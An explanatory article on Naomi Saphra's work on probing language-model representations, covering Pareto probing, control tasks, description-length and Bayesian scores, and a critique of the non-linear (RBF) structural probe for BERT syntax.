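# Naomi Saphra's work on probing: Pareto probing and the non-linear structural probe

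## What a probe is and why researchers disagree about how simple it should be

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal vectors of a neural network. Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models learn, coauthored two papers on building and judging probes. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Tiago Pimentel, Saphra, Adina Williams and Ryan Cotterell proposed judging probes by accuracy and complexity together; Pimentel and Saphra share first authorship. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021), Jennifer White, Pimentel, Saphra and Cotterell tested whether a probe that recovers a sentence's grammatical tree does better when it doesn't have to be linear. Both papers concern when a probe's success shows that a model's vectors encode a structure, and when the probe has simply learned the task itself.

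### An ordinary probing study

For example, the property could be part of speech and the network could be BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT computes a vector for each word in a sentence, which has 768 numbers in the standard-size version. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "love" has a different vector in "love is blind" than in "they love cheese". Researchers call such vectors contextual representations.

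The experimenter first freezes BERT, so that nothing in the study can change its weights. She then feeds it sentences from a treebank, a corpus in which every word carries a part-of-speech tag and its grammatical links, and stores the vector **h** that BERT computes for each word. (BERT splits some words into pieces, and the usual remedy is to average the pieces' vectors.) An English treebank of ordinary size yields about 200,000 vectors for training and 25,000 for testing. The probe itself can be a single line:

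p(t | **h**) = softmax(**Wh**)

Here **W** is a matrix with one row for each tag. Multiplying it by **h** gives every tag a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only **W**, to make the correct tags in the training sentences as probable as possible. The experimenter then runs the probe on held-out words and counts how often the most probable tag is correct.

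The resulting percentage is hard to interpret by itself. A score of 97% might mean that BERT's vectors distinguish nouns from verbs. But most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that only identified each word and gave its usual tag would also do well. Careful researchers therefore also run the same probe on vectors that contain no context. Some use fastText, which learns one vector for each word type (a distinct word, as opposed to a token, which is a single occurrence of it). Two cruder baselines are one-hot vectors, which give each word type a separate code, and random vectors, which are drawn once for each type. In *Pareto Probing* the "one-hot" vectors also begin as random draws, but training adjusts them together with the probe, which in effect lets the probe learn its own word vectors.

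Probes can also test for grammatical properties that are harder than part of speech. A dependency tree represents a sentence's grammar as links between words, each running from a head to a word that depends on it. Saphra's doctoral thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (2021), uses the example sentence "Socrates asked the student trick questions". The path from "Socrates" to "trick" runs through "asked" and "questions", which makes three links, so the distance between the two words is 3. In dependency arc labelling, a common probing task, the probe receives the vectors of two linked words and predicts the relation between them, such as subject or object.

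### The case for simple probes

The probe in the example is linear, which means it can only divide the space of vectors with flat boundaries. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the best-known argument for using only linear probes. They worked with image classifiers, which end in a linear classifier. The layers before it have to produce features that a linear classifier can use, so a linear probe at an earlier layer measures how far the network has progressed toward such features. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, with almost no increases along the way.

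That fall cannot come from added information, because a layer can only pass on or lose the information it receives. Alain and Bengio compared a photograph of a lion with a dump of an image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would help someone facing the lion. They also used linear probes for the practical reason that fitting one is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a false optimum.

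However, the argument applies poorly to language models. Alain and Bengio probed their networks for the same labels the networks were trained to predict, and even then they described linear separability in the middle layers as a by-product of training. BERT was trained to predict missing words, which does not require parts of speech to be linearly separable at any layer.

A linear probe is also less innocent than it looks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their control task assigns each word type a random tag and keeps it for every occurrence, so that "love" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. No language model can have learned these tags, and the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the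 first contextual layer of ELMo, an older contextual model, they compared a linear probe with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with a hidden layer between input and output:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

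The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. The large MLP scores an extra tenth of a point, but it can also learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the nonsense tags right.

Selectivity can also change how researchers judge a representation. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than one on the first layer, but higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it there.

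Selectivity has a weakness as a measure because a control tag depends only on the word type. Any vector that makes the word easy to recognise therefore makes the control task easier, whatever the probe's capacity. Low selectivity may reflect either a strong probe or a vector that clearly identifies its word. For example, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a method that obtains the tags by prompting a language model reached 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

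On harder tasks, too, a probe can be accurate without being selective. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find each word's head in the dependency tree, the MLP was more accurate than the simpler bilinear probe (92.3% to 89.0%), but its selectivity was −0.7. They allowed that one might still prefer an MLP tuned for selectivity in such a case, because the simpler probe could not extract some of the information about trees. The experimenter must judge how many points of accuracy should outweigh a point of selectivity.

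Even so, researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to current language models by assigning the random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning instead of to word types, because its probes might have used position as a shortcut. A control task guards only against the shortcut that the experimenter thought to test for.

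### Charging the probe for its complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, wanted a single score that would make the choice of probe matter less. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have the vectors but only Alice has the tags, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens her message, because a tag to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it also count. The total is the description length, and a shorter one means a stronger regularity between vectors and tags.

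They measured how much the probe adds to the code length in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, and the number of bits this takes depends on how far the weights depart from a prior distribution that she and Bob have agreed on. In the online code, she sends the first 0.1% of the tags uncompressed and never sends the weights. Both sides train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses it to compress the next portion. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until the whole dataset has been sent. If a probe needs many examples before it predicts well, the early portions take more bits to send.

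The advantage of description length over accuracy is clearest on ELMo's lowest layer, where vectors do not yet depend on context. There a standard MLP scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random control tags, so judging by accuracy alone, the vectors would seem to encode the random tags better. The variational code needed 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, and the online code needed 173 and 302. Across ten probe settings, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, and description length never did.

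The score always depends on an earlier choice about which probes count as simple. *Pareto Probing* objects that an experimenter can always choose a prior that favours some probes over others, whether or not it matches anyone's idea of complexity. The objection applies most strongly to the variational code. The online code needs no explicit prior over weights, but its result still depends on the probe's architecture and training procedure, which determine what the probe learns quickly. Both codes also add fit and complexity into one total, so two representations can get the same score for different reasons. *Pareto Probing* instead keeps the two quantities separate and looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of probes that no other probe beats on both.

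### The case against restricting the probe

The sharpest challenge to all of this came from a group that included three of the four authors of *Pareto Probing*. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, began from the common description of probing as finding out how much information a representation contains about a property, and took it literally. The amount is the mutual information between the tag T and the representation R:

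I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss is never below it, so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information the vector carries about the tag. A more accurate probability model gives a tighter bound. Researchers who want to measure this information should therefore use the best probe available, however large, and the worry that the probe has "just learned the task" no longer makes sense.

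Suppose that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues called this assumption mild, since there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. Some function could then, in principle, recover the sentence S from its vectors, so the vectors contain at least as much information about the tags T as the sentence does. They cannot contain more, because processing never adds information. Hence I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S)). An ideal, unrestricted probe would therefore measure how far a sentence determines its parts of speech, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT. The proof does not rely on BERT's training, so it would also hold for a network with random weights whose vectors never coincided.

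This argument seems decisive against anyone who defines probing by information alone, but it leaves out the effort of extracting the information, which the lion example was meant to show. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues trained the strongest probes they could, and BERT's vectors still yielded more information about part of speech than fastText's in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Ideal probes could not produce that result, because a contextual vector contains the word's identity and therefore everything fastText could supply. Real probes, trained on limited data, do not extract all of it. The researchers acknowledged this and called on the field to define "ease of extraction", but did not attempt a definition themselves.

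### Saphra's earlier doubts about probes

Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, tracked a language model over 50 passes through its training data to see when it learned part of speech, word meaning and topic. Ordinary probes helped little because their results stayed roughly flat while the model's predictions improved and its vectors changed substantially.

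They used SVCCA, which Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced in *SVCCA* (2017). It takes two networks' vectors for the same words, discards the directions in which each set hardly varies, and finds the combinations of the remaining dimensions that correlate most strongly across the two sets. It then averages those correlations to give a similarity score between 0 and 1.

Saphra and Lopez used the score to compare the language model after each pass with separate networks they had trained to predict tags. In the recurrent layers, which carry context from word to word, the model was most similar to the part-of-speech network, and its similarity to the topic network took longest to settle.

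Saphra and Lopez gave the reason for doubting simple probes that *Pareto Probing* later took up. Training does not shape most intermediate representations so that a linear transformation can extract the property in question, so a linear probe can fail even when the property is present. In their example, a probe cannot find a word's tag in the lowest layer but can find it one layer up. The lowest layer may still encode the tag in a form that the probe cannot decode but that suits the recurrent layer above, which has access to context. The probe's failure therefore does not show that the tag depends on context.

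They also criticised complex probes, which in their view give neither a strict measure of information nor an interpretable picture of how the vectors are organised. Because they criticised both kinds, later papers can fairly cite their discussion for different points. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues cite it for the advantage of simple probes, which may reveal structure that other parts of a system can use, while *Pareto Probing* cites it as a criticism of using simple probes indiscriminately.

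SVCCA only partly avoids the assumption that a layer encodes properties linearly. It compares the layer's vectors with another network's vectors instead of with tags, so a linear classifier no longer needs to be able to predict the tags from the layer. But it searches only for linear combinations of those vectors, so two layers that encode the same property in different non-linear ways could still receive a low score.

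## Comparing representations by accuracy and complexity together

Saphra and Lopez had criticized both simple and complex probes, so choosing a better probe size would not have resolved their objections. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues instead trained probes of many sizes on each representation and compared the whole range of results.

### How Pareto probing works

The experimenter picks a task, such as part-of-speech labelling, and a measure of probe complexity. She then trains many probes on each representation, varying how tightly she restricts them, and records their complexity and accuracy. For each representation, she discards every probe that is both more complex and less accurate than another. The remaining probes form the representation's Pareto frontier, which shows the highest accuracy any probe achieved up to a given complexity.

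If one representation's frontier lies above another's at every complexity, the first dominates the second. When the frontiers cross, the experimenter can compare their Pareto hypervolumes, the areas under them. If the complexity measure has no upper limit, the experimenter must first set a cap to keep the area finite. Dividing the area by the cap puts the score between 0 and 1. Pimentel and colleagues advise reporting the curves along with the score, since a single number does not show the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

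The cap can decide the winner. Take an invented case in which three probes survive for representation A, with complexity and accuracy of (0.1, 0.60), (0.4, 0.80) and (0.9, 0.85), and two survive for representation B, at (0.05, 0.70) and (0.5, 0.75). Between complexities 0.1 and 0.4, A's best accuracy is 0.60, so that stretch adds 0.3 × 0.60 to its area. With the cap at 1, the totals are:

A: 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.665

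B: 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.690

B wins because its simplest probes are better. If the cap is 2, both frontiers stay flat from 1 to 2, which adds 0.85 to A's area and 0.75 to B's. Dividing by 2 gives A 0.758 and B 0.720, so A wins. The two would tie at a cap of 1.25, and the representations give the experimenter no basis for choosing a cap above or below that.

Pimentel and colleagues faced this problem with the nuclear norm, one of their four measures. They capped it at 400 when they scored the simple tasks and cut off their parsing curves at 700, although some of their probes had norms in the thousands. They did not explain their choice of limits.

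### Four measures of complexity

Two of the measures apply only to linear probes, whose predictions depend on a single matrix **W**. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The nuclear norm is their sum. The experimenter adds it to the quantity that training minimises:

−Σ log p(t | **h**) + λ‖**W**‖\*

The first term is the probe's loss on the correct tags, and λ sets how strongly large matrices are penalized. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with this objective for each language, representation and task, varying λ from 2⁻¹⁰ to 8 and including runs with no penalty.

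Rank is the number of singular values above zero, or roughly how many independent directions in the vector the probe can use. To keep it at or below r, the experimenter builds **W** as the product of two thinner matrices whose shared dimension is r. Pimentel and colleagues trained another 50 probes this way. Rank has the advantage of a natural maximum, because it cannot exceed the number of labels. Capping it also limits what a probe can compute, whereas a penalty on the norm only discourages some solutions. The nuclear norm is the closest convex approximation to rank and varies continuously, so it allows finer gradations.

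Neither measure can compare a linear probe with an MLP. To do that, Pimentel and colleagues measured how well a probe memorises random labels, an idea they took from work on image classifiers. They shuffled the labels in the training data, trained the same architecture on them, and used its training accuracy as its complexity. This method needs no prior over weights and no change to the training procedure. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are similar, but they fix one random label for each word type and test the probe on held-out text, whereas shuffling gives each occurrence of a word its own label. Pimentel and colleagues applied their method to 50 randomly chosen MLPs for each combination, with zero to five hidden layers (zero makes the probe linear) and hidden sizes from 32 to 1,024.

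The last measure, called "fully shuffled", also scrambles the word order before the language model processes the text. Real sentences contain regularities that may help a probe memorise even random labels, and scrambling removes most of them. The difference between the two memorisation scores therefore indicates how much a type of probe depends on the ordinary structure of language. In English parsing, the probes memorised much less when the text was scrambled. The measure makes sense only for contextual representations, because fastText gives a word the same vector regardless of word order.

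The label-shuffled measure is meant to measure the probe's complexity, but it depends partly on the representation. FastText gives every occurrence of "the" the same vector, so no probe, however large, can memorise different tags for different occurrences. BERT gives each occurrence its own vector, so a large probe can tell them apart. The same architecture can therefore count as simpler on fastText than on BERT.

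### Results on the simple tasks

Pimentel and colleagues used treebanks in five languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection that annotates many languages under one scheme. They probed multilingual BERT, fastText, one-hot vectors and random vectors. The table gives each representation's part-of-speech hypervolume under the nuclear norm. The last row is the accuracy of a dictionary lookup that uses no vectors. It gives each word its most common tag in the training data, and unknown words the most common tag overall.

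| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| fastText | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| One-hot | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Dictionary lookup (accuracy) | 86% | 86% | 87% | 72% | 83% |

FastText beats BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, even though it has no access to the sentence. Dictionary lookup explains much of this, because if it can tag 86% of English words correctly, context can matter only for the rest. The frontiers for the MLPs were also nearly flat, meaning that probes with little capacity to memorise did about as well as probes with a lot. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech labelling gives no reason to think BERT encodes more syntax than fastText does.

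The result depends on the measure of complexity, however. Under rank, BERT leads fastText in Basque (0.78 to 0.76) and Finnish (0.80 to 0.78), and fastText keeps its lead only in Turkish (0.76 to 0.75). This may be because the nuclear norm depends on the scale of the vectors. If every number in BERT's vectors were doubled, a probe could make the same predictions with weights half as large, so its complexity would halve under the norm but stay the same under rank. Pimentel and colleagues do not describe putting the representations on a common scale, so some of fastText's advantage under the norm may come from differences in scale.

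Pimentel and colleagues also state that fastText and one-hot vectors dominate BERT in the same three languages at any complexity. This cannot be true of one-hot vectors alone, because a frontier that is higher everywhere must have a larger area under it, and the one-hot areas are slightly smaller than BERT's in all three languages. The claim can be true of the pair if at least one of them beats BERT at each complexity. One-hot vectors do best with the simplest probes, which can use little more than the identity of the word. They conclude that anyone who cared only about simplicity would have to prefer one-hot vectors to BERT, which they call nonsensical.

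Even this limited success may partly reflect how complexity was measured. The one-hot vectors are trained along with the probe, but the penalty in the published objective covers only **W**. Training can lengthen the word vectors and shrink **W** to match, and it can move each word to wherever its tag is easiest to read, all without adding to the norm. Label shuffling does count this added flexibility, because the word vectors also help to memorise the random labels. Under that measure, the one-hot score in Basque falls to 0.57, below the 0.63 for random vectors, and one-hot vectors beat random ones in none of the five languages. Some of the reversal must come from the switch to MLPs, which can learn more from random vectors than a linear probe can. But a reversal is also what one would expect if the norm had undercounted the complexity of one-hot probes.

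### Why random vectors can do well

In her thesis, Saphra explained how random word vectors can be better inputs for a part-of-speech probe than learned ones. Training places related words near each other, so "philosophy" ends up close to "philosophical". This is useful for many purposes, but it makes it harder for a linear probe to learn that "philosophy" is almost always a noun and "philosophical" is not. Random vectors have no such clusters. Every word is far from every other, so the probe can learn something close to a dictionary of words and their usual tags. On this account, a high score for random vectors is evidence about how learned vectors are arranged, and it undermines the assumption that a representation is better if a probe scores higher on it.

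The explanation is plausible, but the hypervolumes support it only modestly. Fixed random vectors come last by a wide margin in the table above. Across both simple tasks and all the measures, they score higher than BERT only once, by 0.52 to 0.50, on part of speech in Marathi under label shuffling. Marathi has by far the smallest of the five treebanks, and a probe can memorise each word's tag most easily when there are few words. With a large vocabulary, a linear probe has too few dimensions to separate the words, and the clusters in learned vectors start to help because words with nearby vectors often share a tag.

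### The case for harder tasks

Pimentel and colleagues call part-of-speech and arc labelling "toyish" and propose full dependency parsing instead, in which the probe must find the head of every word in the sentence. For this they simplified an existing parser. One MLP turns each word's vector into a description of the word as a possible head, and another describes it as a possible dependent. A learned matrix combines the two into a score for word i as the head of word j:

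score(i, j) = **h**ᵢ,headᵀ **W** **h**ⱼ,dependent

A softmax again gives probabilities, and the probe chooses the most probable head for each word. The choices need not form a tree. Accuracy is the share of words with the correct head, and the label-shuffled version permutes the heads within each sentence. The original parser also contained an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information along the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues removed it, so that all knowledge of context had to come from the vectors. These are the hypervolumes under label shuffling:

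| Language | BERT | fastText | Random | One-hot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

BERT now leads clearly in Basque, English and Finnish. Two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, score 0.57 and 0.54 in English, so the advantage is not unique to BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that contextual representations encode much more about syntax than non-contextual ones.

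Comparing parsing with arc labelling under the same measure is a fair way to see how much of this is due to the harder task. From arc labelling to parsing, BERT's lead over fastText grows from 0.02 to 0.13 in Finnish, from 0.04 to 0.10 in Basque and from 0.11 to 0.17 in English. It barely changes in Turkish, from 0.03 to 0.04, and in Marathi a tie becomes a small deficit. Parsing therefore reveals a difference in Finnish and Basque that arc labelling mostly hid, and the general conclusion needs an exception for Marathi that the paper does not make. The size of the Marathi treebank may again be responsible, since a small set of labels is easy to memorise and even modest probes will then count as complex.

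A more serious doubt is that some of BERT's lead could come from word order, with no knowledge of grammar involved. In "the dog chased the cat", the two occurrences of "the" have the same fastText vector, so a probe without an LSTM must give them the same head and get at least one wrong. BERT's vectors also reflect a word's position, which alone would let a probe separate the two and guess that a head is nearby. A BERT with random weights would have been a useful control, because its vectors also vary with position and context but don't reflect any training. All of the baselines give each word type a single vector, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of using the sentence as context from the benefit of having learned about syntax.

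The argument for parsing can also look circular. One reason given for the new task in the abstract in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's conference papers, is that its results "conform closer to accepted rankings" of representations. If researchers keep a task when BERT does better and call it toyish when fastText does better, their probes can never show that BERT encodes less syntax than they thought.

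Pimentel and colleagues have a reasonable defence, because the accepted ranking rests on evidence from outside probing. BERT and its relatives became famous by improving results on demanding tasks such as question answering. But that evidence concerns general usefulness, and a model could answer questions well for reasons other than syntax. The dictionary lookup is stronger evidence because it does not involve BERT. A task that a lookup can mostly solve is a poor test of what a representation encodes about context, whichever representation scores highest. Parsing did not always produce the expected ranking either, with Marathi as an exception. The lookup result justifies rejecting part-of-speech labelling as a test of syntax, but it gives less reason to reject arc labelling, where the lookup scored only 58% to 68%.

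### Bayesian evidence as a rival score

Pimentel and colleagues tried to connect their nuclear norm with description length, which requires a prior over the probe's weights. They proposed a prior proportional to exp(−λ/2 · ‖**W**‖\*²) and incorrectly stated that it is equivalent to a matrix version of the normal distribution. The normal distribution corresponds to the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared singular values, whereas the squared nuclear norm is the square of their sum. For the 2×2 identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1, the squared Frobenius norm is 2 and the squared nuclear norm is 4.

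Pimentel and colleagues later added a description of their MLPs in a second version of the paper, but repeated the claim. The experiments do not depend on that claim, since they penalise the nuclear norm directly. This penalty corresponds to a different prior, proportional to exp(−λ‖**W**‖\*), so a link to description length remains. But the two priors favour different probes, because a normal prior shrinks all the singular values, while the nuclear norm tends to push the small ones to zero and so lower the rank.

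Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, made the prior central to their method. Cotterell is an author of both papers. They score a representation and a probe together by the Bayesian evidence, the probability that the pair gives to the correct labels before any training:

p(labels | vectors, probe design) = ∫ p(labels | f) p(f | vectors, probe design) df

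Here f stands for the probe's outputs. The evidence is the average probability of the correct labels over random draws of the probe's weights from the prior. A probe that is too rigid almost never produces those labels, while one that is too flexible spreads its probability over so many possible labellings that each receives only a small share. The evidence thus penalises excess complexity without a separate measure of it. For each representation, Immer and colleagues search over linear probes, neural networks and strengths of regularisation, and keep the design with the highest evidence.

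They cite *Pareto Probing* among the studies in which random vectors matched or beat trained ones, and attribute such results to overfitting. In their own experiments on 28 tasks, random vectors never outperformed pre-trained ones. Overfitting fits the case of Marathi, where a probe on BERT has few examples to learn from, but it fits the larger treebanks less well. Pimentel and colleagues argued that their linear probes underfitted there because they had so much data and so few features.

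Immer and colleagues also found that fastText can serve better than BERT for some tasks concerning word forms and grammar. Their finding supports the surprising result better than the original hypervolumes do, because it does not depend on a cap or on the scale of a norm. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* suggests a possible cause, which is that fastText concentrates its linguistic information in fewer neurons than BERT does. But that alone could not explain fastText's lead under the nuclear norm, because rotating BERT's vectors could gather the information into fewer neurons without changing the norm or rank of the matrix a probe needs.

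A practical advantage of using evidence is that it selects the probe automatically, so nobody has to decide where to cap complexity. The experimenter still decides which designs and priors to include in the search, so the objection that Pimentel and colleagues raised against priors also applies here, though less strongly. The method also returns only one number for each representation, so a researcher who wants to know whether BERT does better only when the probe is large would still need the Pareto curves.

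In her thesis, Saphra credited *Pareto Probing* with going further than work that judges a single probe, but she argued that the accuracy of any family of classifiers does not show in an interpretable way how a representation is organised. She therefore turned to structural probes, which test whether the distances between vectors reflect grammar.

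## Testing whether syntax is encoded non-linearly

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used the original structural probe, which is linear, to test whether a network's vectors contain whole dependency trees, with every pair of words at the right distance. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the probe's distance with a non-linear one and recovered more accurate trees in six languages. They concluded that BERT encodes at least some syntax non-linearly, but this does not follow, given their equation for the new distance.

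### The structural probe

The probe is a single matrix **B**, which transforms each word's vector **h**. The distance between two words is the ordinary straight-line distance between their transformed vectors:

d(i, j) = ‖**Bh**ᵢ − **Bh**ⱼ‖

The experimenter trains **B** on sentences from a treebank. For each pair of words she compares the squared distance with the number of links between the words in the tree, and training adjusts **B** to reduce the total error:

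Σ |tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)²|

She divides each sentence's total by the square of its length, so that long sentences do not dominate.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and geometry suggests why. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", the word "asked" is linked to "Socrates", "student" and "questions", and any two of those three are two links apart. Unsquared distances cannot reproduce this, because "asked" would have to lie halfway between each pair at once. Squared distances can, if every link is one unit long and at right angles to all the others, since by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them.

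The experimenter recovers a tree from the predicted distances with Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between a word in the tree and a word outside it. The result is the minimum spanning tree, which joins all the words with the smallest total distance. UUAS (unlabeled undirected attachment score) is the percentage of true links that this tree contains, ignoring direction. A second score, DSpr, is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, so it also covers words that are far apart in the tree.

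On English newspaper text, Hewitt and Manning obtained a UUAS of 81.7 and a DSpr of 0.87 from the sixteenth layer of BERT-large. Linking each word to the next gives a UUAS of 48.9. They also ran a control of the kind that *Pareto Probing* lacked, passing ELMo's context-free word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, and got a UUAS of 59.8. The linear probe is still in use. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues trained one at each of 26 points inside BERT.

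### Replacing the distance with a kernel

White and colleagues saw no reason why BERT should store syntax in a form that a linear probe can read. They wanted a non-linear distance that used the same matrix **B** as the linear probe and had no other trainable parameters. A neural network probe would have had many more parameters, so any improvement might have come from its size.

Kernels made this possible. A kernel κ(x, y) is a similarity score that equals the dot product of x and y after some mapping φ has moved both into another space, often one with many more dimensions. The experimenter never has to compute φ, because the kernel alone gives the squared distance in that space:

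‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)

If κ is the ordinary dot product, this is the ordinary squared distance. White and colleagues tried three others, writing **x** for **Bh**ᵢ and **y** for **Bh**ⱼ:

- polynomial: (**x** · **y** + c)^d
- sigmoid: tanh(a **x** · **y** + b)
- radial basis function (RBF): exp(−‖**x** − **y**‖² / 2σ²)

The polynomial kernel lets the probe use products of up to d dimensions. The RBF kernel equals 1 when the two transformed vectors are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ.

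The sigmoid kernel does not always give a valid distance when a and b are positive, although White and colleagues state that it does. If a and b are both 1 and the transformed vectors are the single numbers 1 and 3, the formula gives 0.964 − 1.999 + 1.000, or about −0.035, but a squared distance cannot be negative. Poor results with this kernel are therefore weak evidence about BERT.

White and colleagues also added two regularisers to the training objective, both penalties on the matrix **A** = **B**ᵀ**B**. Penalising the squared Frobenius norm keeps the entries of **A** small, while penalising the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, favours a low rank. Because **A** has this form, its trace equals the nuclear norm, which *Pareto Probing* had used to measure complexity.

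In this paper, however, White and colleagues compared the probes' complexity by counting parameters, though they acknowledged that this might not be a good proxy. They rejected Hewitt and Liang's selectivity because its control tasks apply to word types, whereas a syntax tree describes a whole sentence.

### Results in six languages

The experiment used treebanks from Universal Dependencies and the last layer of multilingual BERT. White and colleagues took up to 12,000 sentences for each language and used 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing.

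| Language | Linear UUAS | Polynomial UUAS | Sigmoid UUAS | RBF UUAS | Linear DSpr | RBF DSpr |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 43.14 | 60.99 | 0.6737 | 0.6937 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 41.62 | 62.77 | 0.7382 | 0.7213 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 53.14 | 63.08 | 0.7560 | 0.7382 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 44.48 | 71.87 | 0.7026 | 0.6918 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 44.30 | 56.96 | 0.5116 | 0.5379 |
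| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 51.77 | 61.67 | 0.6784 | 0.6841 |

The RBF probe recovered more links than the linear probe in every language, with gains from 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. White and colleagues checked these gains with paired permutation tests, which repeatedly swap the two probes' results at random to see how often chance alone produces so large a difference. All six gains were significant at the 5% level. But DSpr fell in English, Finnish and Korean.

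White and colleagues reasoned that non-linearity in general could not explain the improvement, because the other kernels did not help consistently. The polynomial results support this argument only weakly. When the degree d is 1, the constant c cancels out and the polynomial distance is the linear distance, so a polynomial probe with a well-chosen degree should do at least about as well as the linear one, but in Basque it scored eight points lower. White and colleagues do not report the values of c and d they used, and the low score may be due to those values or to a failure of training.

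### Why the RBF distance gives the same trees

The kernel of two identical vectors is 1, so the squared RBF distance is:

2 − 2 exp(−‖**Bh**ᵢ − **Bh**ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF distance depends on the words only through ‖**Bh**ᵢ − **Bh**ⱼ‖², the squared linear distance. When the linear distance rises, the exponential term shrinks and the RBF distance rises, so pairs of words have the same order from closest to farthest under both distances.

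Suppose three pairs of words have squared linear distances of 1, 1.5 and 3, and 2σ² is 1. Their squared RBF distances are 1.26, 1.55 and 1.90. The RBF kernel changes the gaps between the distances but keeps their order.

Prim's algorithm uses only the order, because at each step it just picks the shortest available link. For the same **B**, then, the two distances produce the same tree and the same UUAS. DSpr is a rank correlation, so it stays the same as well. (Very large distances could round to the same number on a computer and create ties, but that would be an error of arithmetic.)

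Any tree recovered with the RBF probe could therefore also be recovered with a linear probe. The matrix that scored 62.77 in English with the RBF distance would score the same with the linear distance, so a better linear transformation exists than the one learned by training the original probe. The experiment shows that the linear baseline could have been stronger, but it gives no evidence that the additional links are encoded non-linearly.

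UUAS and DSpr depend only on the order of distances, so neither could detect whether the number of links between words follows a curve instead of rising in proportion to squared vector distance. Syntax could still be encoded non-linearly in this sense, but the RBF distance would be a poor candidate for the curve, since its square never exceeds 2 and many words are three or more links apart.

No one appears to have published this objection to White and colleagues, or a reply to it. Later work such as *Derivational Probing* (2025) cites their probe as a refinement of the linear one without raising the point. But the observations behind it were in print before their paper. Hewitt and Manning noted in an appendix that squaring the distance does not change the order of word pairs, the tree, or any of their scores. They left open which function of distance would work best, and suggested that the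 answer might depend on the gradients, which determine how training adjusts **B**. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* that the order of the distances is enough to recover the tree. Pimentel and Cotterell co-wrote both that paper and *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*.

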